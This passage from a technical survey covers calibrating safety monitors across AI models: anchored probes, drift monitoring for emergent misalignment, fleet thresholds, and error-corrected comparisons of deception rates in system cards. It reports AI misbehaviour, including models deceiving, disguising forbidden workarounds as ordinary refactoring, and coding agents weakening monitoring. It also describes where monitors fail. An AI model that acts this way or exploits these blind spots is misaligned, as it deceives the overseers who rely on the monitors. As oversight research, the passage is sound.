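So far, the reference examples have been used to correct a monitor's scores. Bakker and Louizos use them inside the monitor so that one probe can work on many models. An ordinary probe cannot do this because each model arranges its activations differently. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. But on safety tasks, the transferred probe's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

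Their method describes a case by how close it lies to a fixed list of examples, which they call anchors. The model first reads every anchor. For a new case x, the method joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, g(x), and measures the angle between that list and the corresponding list for each anchor a:

angle(x, a) = arccos [ g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(a)‖) ]

With 600 anchors, each case becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor for every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can score another's. The operator has to run the new model on the anchors once, but needs no labels from it.

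Bakker and Louizos tested this on trivia, safety and mathematics tasks. For trivia and safety, they used three Qwen models, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, where the probe had to predict partway through a solution whether it would be correct, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They treated each model in turn as the new one and used probes from the others. They either averaged the results of all these probes or selected the one that had worked best on the other known models.

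On average, the selected probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5, the value for guessing) of an anchored probe trained on the new model itself. They kept 99% for predicting a model's answers to trivia questions, 91% for predicting the correct answers, 88% for mathematics and 85% for safety.

The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would label a model's reply unsafe. The table gives results for prompts from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages.

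| Probe | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, ToxicChat | TPR at 10% FPR, BeaverTails | TPR at 10% FPR, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Anchored, trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 | 82.0% | 65.9% |
| Anchored, from another model (average) | 0.811 | 0.816 | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| Anchored, from another model (selected) | 0.864 | 0.836 | 63.5% | 53.0% |

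On BeaverTails, the selected probes kept 81% of the above-chance AUROC, slightly below the 85% average for safety. The loss was larger at a fixed false-positive rate, where they missed 36.5% of unsafe replies, compared with 18% for a probe trained on the same model. These detection rates are uncertain because most of the models gave few unsafe replies to the prompts.

Transfer was less reliable for models outside the original group. On ToxicChat, the selected probes had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails, all three were lower, at 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575. The BeaverTails figures are rough because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, and one test set for OLMo-3 contained no unsafe replies.

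The failure on mathematics is clearer. Probes from other models had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787. The information was therefore present in the model's activations, but the probes from other models did not detect it. Part of the reason may be that GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the other models in that test, sends each token through only some of its components.

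A probe could transfer well from one model to another but fail in the reverse direction. On BeaverTails, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.829 on Mistral-7B, while a probe trained on Mistral had 0.429 on Llama, worse than guessing. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, but the reverse gave 0.505. Transfer to a model tended to be poor when that model did badly on the questions. An operator would need labels to use this as a warning, because measuring how well a model does requires knowing the right answers.

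Safety probes also performed worse when the prompts and the model changed together. Probes transferred from BeaverTails to ToxicChat and to a new model averaged an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the other direction. ToxicChat's prompts were further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails' prompts were from the ToxicChat anchors. This suggests that anchors, like the cohorts used in speaker recognition, should cover the cases the monitor will be used on.

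The anchor text could differ between models. In one test, Bakker and Louizos represented each anchor by the model's own reply to the anchor prompt. When the prompts came from the same dataset, this changed the selected probes' AUROC by at most 0.027. This result is encouraging for reference sets made of a model's own replies, but AUROC measures only how well the probes ranked cases.

### Why a portable ranking is not a portable threshold

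Neither of these measures tests whether a threshold set on one model works on another. The AUROC uses no threshold, and the detection rates use whichever threshold gives a false-positive rate of exactly 10% on the new model. Finding that threshold requires harmless cases from the new model. If the operator kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate could be higher or lower than 10%, and these results don't show which.

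If two models' activations differed only by a rotation and a uniform stretch, every angle would be the same in both models, so the probe's scores would be identical and the old threshold would still work. But adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles, and Shire and Kim found that updates can move a model's average activation a long way.

Each transferred probe also standardizes the angles with the mean and standard deviation from the model it was trained on. If a new model's activations lie closer together, its angles will be smaller and the scores may all shift in one direction, which would put the old threshold in the wrong place.

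Setting a new threshold on harmless cases would correct the false-positive rate but not the weak detection. Even with the threshold placed perfectly for a 10% false-positive rate, the selected probes caught only 63.5% of unsafe BeaverTails replies. At those rates, if one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1% of the flagged replies would actually be unsafe.

### Distance from a model's starting point

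Researchers can also use shared prompts to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Its monitor scores a version of the model as a whole rather than a single conversation.

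The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find a direction for each trait in a model's activations, they gave the model instructions that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, then subtracted one average activation from the other. During fine-tuning, the model regularly read the same 115 neutral prompts. The monitor measured how far its average activation h had moved from the starting value h₀ along each trait's direction d:

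drift = (h − h₀) · d / ‖h₀‖

Dividing by the length of h₀ puts different models on a more comparable scale. The typical size of activations varied by a factor of about 80 across models, and without this step that variation would outweigh all other differences.

For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nghiem and colleagues trained a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before or at the same time as the measured misbehaviour.

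All four models shared the 6% threshold, but each had its own regression, fitted to 156 labelled versions of that model. The common scale therefore came from labels as well as shared prompts. The test was also easier than it may sound, because many of the safe versions were easy to recognize. This was because one of the three new datasets was meant to cause misalignment but did not, and training on it generally changed the models very little.

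Total drift was a poor measure of risk. Two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The seven separate values distinguished them. An operator who treated every large change as dangerous would have raised a false alarm about the first version, and one who normalized away the size of the change could have missed the second.

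Nghiem and colleagues also tested the approach on two larger 14-billion-parameter models held out of the main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model and Phi-4. They conclude that the signal can persist in new settings but that reliable use may require recalibration. For example, when they updated all of a model's weights instead of small added matrices, nearly all of the drift occurred within the first ten training steps. After that, the amount of drift no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

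## Setting thresholds across many models

An operator running many AI models can set thresholds in four ways. The simplest is to apply the same threshold to every model's raw scores. The operator can instead set a separate threshold for each model, apply one threshold to scores calibrated to a false-positive rate (FPR), or apply one threshold to calibrated probabilities of harm.

| Design | Data needed for each new model | What stays equal | What can differ |
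|---|---|---|---|
| One raw threshold | None | Only the number itself | FPR, detection rate, probability of harm |
| A threshold for each model | Harmless cases for a target FPR, harmful cases for a target detection rate | Whatever the operator aimed for, at that threshold | Everything else, including what a raw score means |
| One threshold on FPR-calibrated scores | Harmless cases, including enough high-scoring ones | FPR at any threshold | Detection rate, probability of harm |
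| One threshold on calibrated probabilities | Harmless cases, harmful cases and a base rate | Probability of harm at the threshold | FPR, detection rate |

Setting a single raw threshold so that 1% of the fleet's harmless cases raise an alarm controls only the average false alarm rate. Individual models can still be far above or below 1%. The guarantee in *ConfGuard* has the same limit because it bounds the average share of false alarms over many machines but doesn't bound the share for the worst machine.

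Separate thresholds and FPR-calibrated scores lead to the same decisions if both are set for a 1% FPR, but they differ in upkeep. Suppose an operator has ten models and three rules, for logging a case, sending it to a reviewer and blocking it. Separate thresholds require 30 numbers, three of which change whenever a model is updated. With calibrated scores, the operator maintains ten curves and three thresholds, and updating a model changes only its curve.

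Calibrated probabilities need the most data, and the base rate is usually the least reliable part of the estimate. But if the probabilities are right, this design makes the best use of a limited number of false alarms.

### How to spend a fixed number of false alarms

Suppose reviewers can handle F false alarms a day across the whole fleet. Model i has Nᵢ cases a day, a share πᵢ of them harmful, and a threshold tᵢ. The operator wants to catch as many harmful cases as possible:

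maximize Σ Nᵢ × πᵢ × TPRᵢ(tᵢ), subject to Σ Nᵢ × (1 − πᵢ) × FPRᵢ(tᵢ) = F

Lowering one model's threshold very slightly catches a few more harmful cases and adds a few more false alarms. The ratio of the two is

extra harmful cases / extra false alarms = [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] × likelihood ratio at tᵢ

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the odds of harm for a case that scores exactly tᵢ. If those odds are 1 to 10 on one model and 1 to 100 on another, the operator can lower the first model's threshold to add 100 false alarms and raise the second's to remove 100. The monitor then catches about ten more harmful cases on the first model and one fewer on the second. Such trades keep helping until the odds at the threshold are the same for every model.

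The amount of traffic cancels out of the ratio. A busy model uses more of the false-alarm budget, but its threshold should correspond to the same odds as every other model's. The same rule applies if the operator limits total alarms instead of false alarms. The rule assumes that a higher score is always stronger evidence of harm.

Using the same false-positive rate for every model is the best allocation only if the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio at that rate are also the same for every model. This is true of models A and B, which differ only in scale. It can also be true by coincidence. For example, at a 1% false-positive rate, having 0.24% harmful cases instead of 0.1% would exactly offset model D's weaker evidence.

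### Three models with one budget

Suppose the fleet consists of models B, C and D. B's scores are on a different scale, C has ten times the base rate of the others, and the monitor is less accurate on D. Each day B has 600,000 cases (600 of them harmful), C has 100,000 (1,000 harmful) and D has 300,000 (300 harmful). The operator can handle about 10,000 false alarms a day, which is 1% of all harmless cases.

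| Design | FPR on B, C and D | Harmful cases caught on B, C and D | Total caught, out of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw threshold (3.07) | 1.6%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 383, 283, 6 | 672 |
| Equal FPR | 1%, 1%, 1% | 341, 569, 28 | 938 |
| Equal probability of harm (2.1%) | 0.7%, 6.0%, 0.02% | 305, 828, 2 | 1,135 |

All three designs produce the same number of false alarms. With the raw threshold, nearly all of them come from B, only because B's scores are higher. Equalizing the false-positive rates catches 40% more harmful cases than the raw threshold does, and equalizing the probability of harm adds another 21%.

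The last gain comes mostly from model C. At a 1% FPR on every model, allowing 100 more false alarms would catch about 15 more harmful cases on C, but only 1.5 on B and 0.6 on D. The best allocation therefore shifts false alarms to C, lowering its threshold until the odds match across models.

### Why an operator might still choose equal false-positive rates

The best allocation depends on base rates, which are usually guesses. Suppose the 1% figure for model C came from one unusual week, and the true rate is 0.1%, as on the other models. The thresholds chosen for equal probability would then catch 390 harmful cases out of 1,000, while thresholds chosen for equal false-positive rates would catch 426. An operator who isn't confident in the differences between base rates may do better by ignoring them.

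A wrong guess can also be hard to discover. With a detection rate of 0.5% on model D, reviewers would find about two of its 300 harmful cases a day. If harm on D doubled, they would find about three. The low count would look like evidence that D needs little monitoring. People who want to misuse a model could then move to D without anyone noticing.

Equal false-positive rates also treat harmless users of every model alike. Under the best allocation, a harmless case on C is nine times as likely to raise an alarm as one on B, and more than 300 times as likely as one on D. C's harmless users would face more false alarms because of other people's misuse. This inequality matters a lot if an alarm blocks a reply or suspends an account, and much less if it only adds a transcript to a reviewer's queue.

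As a compromise, the operator can guarantee every model a minimum level of monitoring and allocate the remaining false alarms by odds. If D keeps a 1% false-positive rate and the operator divides the other false alarms between B and C to catch as many harmful cases as possible, the monitor catches 1,085 in total. That is only 50 fewer than the maximum, and it includes 28 cases on D instead of two. The operator could similarly cap the false-positive rate on C to protect its harmless users.

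### When some harms are worse than others

So far, every harmful case has counted equally. But an agent that can delete company data can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text. If a harmful case on model i is wᵢ times as bad as an ordinary one, the operator should equalize

wᵢ × odds of harm at the threshold

If harm from one model would be ten times as bad, the monitor should raise an alarm for that model at one tenth of the odds. Suppose this applies to D, and the operator still allows 10,000 false alarms in total. The threshold becomes a 4.7% probability of harm for B and C and 0.5% for D. D now accounts for about 5,500 of the false alarms instead of 54, and the monitor catches about 41 of its harmful cases instead of two. The number of harmful cases caught across the fleet falls from 1,135 to about 1,000, because the false alarms allotted to D would have let the monitor catch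 more cases, though less severe ones, on other models.

The weights are judgments, and tripling a model's weight has the same effect on its threshold as tripling its base odds. The operator should therefore write down both numbers and the reasons for them.

### Comparing how often models misbehave

Developers also use monitors to compare how often models misbehave. If a monitor flags 2% of the cases from each of two models, their true rates of misbehavior may still differ if the monitor's error rates differ between them. The base-rate formula used earlier with reference prompts corrects for these errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

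Suppose the monitor catches 60% of harmful cases on both models, but its FPR is 1.0% on the first and 1.8% on the second. The estimates are

(2% − 1.0%) / (60% − 1.0%) = 1.7% and (2% − 1.8%) / (60% − 1.8%) = 0.3%

The first model misbehaves about five times as often, although the flag rates are identical. If the monitor had the same error rates on both models, comparing raw flag rates would at least show which model misbehaves more. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, shows that when error rates are equal, the difference between two groups is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which shrinks it but doesn't reverse it.

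The correction needs a lot of data when harm is rare. Suppose the operator has 10,000 ordinary cases, 1,000 known harmless cases and 50 known harmful cases from each model. The estimated difference of 1.4 percentage points then has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the second model might be the worse one. With 10,000 known harmless cases from each model, the margin falls to about one point, which is small enough to tell which model is worse.

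*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a developer measures error rates on one model and uses them for another. Two language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in percentage points | 95% interval |
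|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates was worse than no correction. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error in the numerator. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human-labelled answers of the model in question and uses the judge's marks only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

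Other studies found similar limits. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each side of a comparison separately left a difference anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in an agent's conversations. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's false-positive rate. If it flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate.

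### What system cards report

A system card is a document on a model's capabilities and safety that its developer publishes when releasing the model. Several of OpenAI's recent cards compare models by how often one monitor flags them. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of replies from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. The card gives one pair of accuracy figures for the monitor. In a validation set, 81% of its alarms were real and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations.

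The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on what share of each model's alarms were real. If 81% were real for both models, deception fell by 56%, from 4.6% to 2.0%. If the 81% applied only to o3, and the monitor had the same false-positive rate on both models, deception fell by 70%, to 1.4%. Both readings favour GPT-5 Thinking. They differ because, at the same false-positive rate, an alarm is less likely to be real on a model that deceives less often.

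OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, slightly lower than for GPT-5. In April 2026, the company added tests of how well a monitor could read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor raised many more false alarms on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5 Thinking in one group of tests, and missed more misbehaviour in another. OpenAI thinks many of the apparent false alarms came from how the test defined a correct answer, but the missed cases seemed genuine.

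OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that false positives for fabricated facts may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. It also reports that a monitor of coding agents caught 97.6% of severe cases, based on 21 real transcripts that the monitor classified ten times each, but it doesn't give a separate figure for each model. The card for GPT-5.6 describes how a model can become easier to monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributes to "increased observability, not necessarily increased incidence".

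The card for GPT-6 Astra has the most careful comparison of flag rates. OpenAI (2026) had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work. The monitor flagged 73 severe cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% drop. The difference is too large to be chance, and using the same tasks rules out differences in user requests as the cause. But the card doesn't report FPR or TPR for either model with these counts.

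Without those rates, the improvement could be larger or smaller than it appears. If the monitor had an FPR of 0.03% on both models, about 16 of each model's flags would be false, and severe misbehaviour would have fallen by 69%. If there were no false alarms but the monitor was less than half as likely to catch a severe case from Astra as from the other model, there would be no improvement.

The same card has evidence that monitors' error rates differ between the two models. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the rule. In some of these tests, Sol also caused more false alarms because its harmless solutions included temporary hacks that it later removed. Both differences would make Astra look better than it is. But these were special tests, so their error rates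 can't simply be used in the correction for everyday coding.

OpenAI warns readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the results, but other tests in the card support the direction of the change. One test gave the models very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol in these settings, but the 53% figure measures flags, so misbehaviour itself could have fallen by more or less than that.

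METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's method of rerunning old conversations with a new model. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But the researchers used the same graders to make the predictions and to check them. A grader that missed most of a new model's misbehaviour would miss it both times, and the prediction would still look accurate.

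Flag rates can also change while the model stays the same. In the same study, the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though updates to system prompts may explain part of this. Comparing models on different tasks is even riskier. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions, but it warns against using its data to compare models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Correcting for the monitor's errors would not remove this difference in tasks.

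### What published guidance asks for

Operators have no common standard to follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed frameworks from regulators and independent groups and found that the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting is a significant gap. Even the definition of an incident varies. The EU's AI Act mostly counts harm that has already happened, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if no harm has followed. Two operators could therefore label the same transcript differently and get different error rates from the same monitor.

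The more specific advice on recalibration is mostly about changes to the monitor. According to Fiedler, guides from LangChain and Microsoft recommend rerunning a judge on the same human-labelled examples whenever the judge changes. OpenAI's warning about its moderation scores is also about upgrades to the monitor.

For comparisons between models, Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, the difference in TPR − FPR between the models, and confidence intervals for all of these. A developer should also state whether it measured the error rates separately for each model or used the same rates for all of them. Using the same rates can reduce the labelling needed later, but only after labelled cases from each model have shown that the judge's error rates are similar across models. Fiedler found that even then, shared rates could give a wrong answer with high confidence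 when two models were nearly equal.

### Adding or updating a model

The evidence on updates, cohorts and reference sets suggests the following procedure for a new model or version.

1. Record the exact versions of the monitored model and the monitor, along with the system prompt, the tools and the text format. Change one of these at a time if possible, so that the cause of any shift is clear.
2. Run the reference set through the new model and measure the FPR at the current threshold. An activation probe can use fixed texts, but a guard model needs the new model's own replies.
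3. Fit a new FPR curve on harmless cases from the tasks the model will actually do, and check it on a second set. If reviewers handle whole tasks, count false alarms per task.
4. Score labelled harmful cases from every category. If the monitor no longer ranks them above harmless cases, repair or retrain it before release.
5. Choose the model's FPR within limits that apply to the whole fleet, using its estimated base rate and the severity of the harm it could do.
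6. While both versions are in use, apply each version's own curve to its own cases.
7. After release, compare the share of cases flagged with the share predicted. Review the alarms and a random sample of the other cases, then repeat the third step with harmless cases from real use.

A monitor with a predicted FPR of 1% and a TPR of 57% should flag about 1.06% of cases if one case in 1,000 is harmful. If it flags 2%, the operator needs the reviewers' verdicts to find out whether harmless cases score higher than expected or harmful cases are more common than expected.

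The operator should store the raw score of every case that raised an alarm and the curve in use at the time. Without the raw score, nobody can later check whether the case would raise an alarm under a new curve. The records should also include the number and source of the harmless and harmful cases, the error rates with their margins, and the assumed base rate and severity. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also recording changes made after deployment, because investigators may need those records to explain an incident.

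User reports belong in the same file because they are one of the few sources of real harmful cases that a monitor missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Models with little data

A new model may have only a handful of labelled harmful cases when the operator has to choose its first threshold. Relying on those cases alone gives a noisy estimate, and assuming that the model is like the rest of the fleet may give a wrong one. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, takes a weighted average:

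estimate = w × the model's own average + (1 − w) × the fleet's average, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

Here n is the number of cases from the new model, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a model, and τ is the standard deviation of the models' true averages. The estimate stays close to the fleet's average when there are few cases and moves towards the model's own average as more arrive.

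Suppose the fleet's harmful cases have an average normalized score of 2, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.6, and five harmful cases from a new model average 1.0. The weight w on the new model's own average is then 0.64, and the pooled estimate is 1.36. At a 1% FPR, this implies that the monitor catches 17% of the new model's harmful cases. Using the five cases alone would give 9%, and using the fleet's average alone would give 37%. With 50 cases, w would be 0.95, so the fleet's average would have little effect on the estimate.

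Pooling is much less useful for harmless cases, which are easier to collect. With 1,000 harmless cases and a τ of 0.5, w is 0.996. An intermediate option is to measure the new model's average but take the standard deviation from other models, as Mirghafori and Heck did for speakers.

The main difficulty is estimating τ from a handful of models, several of which may be versions of the same one. If τ is too small, the estimate for an unusual model is pulled too far towards the others, and that model may be the one on which the monitor fails, as happened with the newer Mistral chat version. A pooled estimate can supply a provisional threshold, but a large gap between it and an estimate from the model's own few cases is a reason to collect more harmful cases before release.
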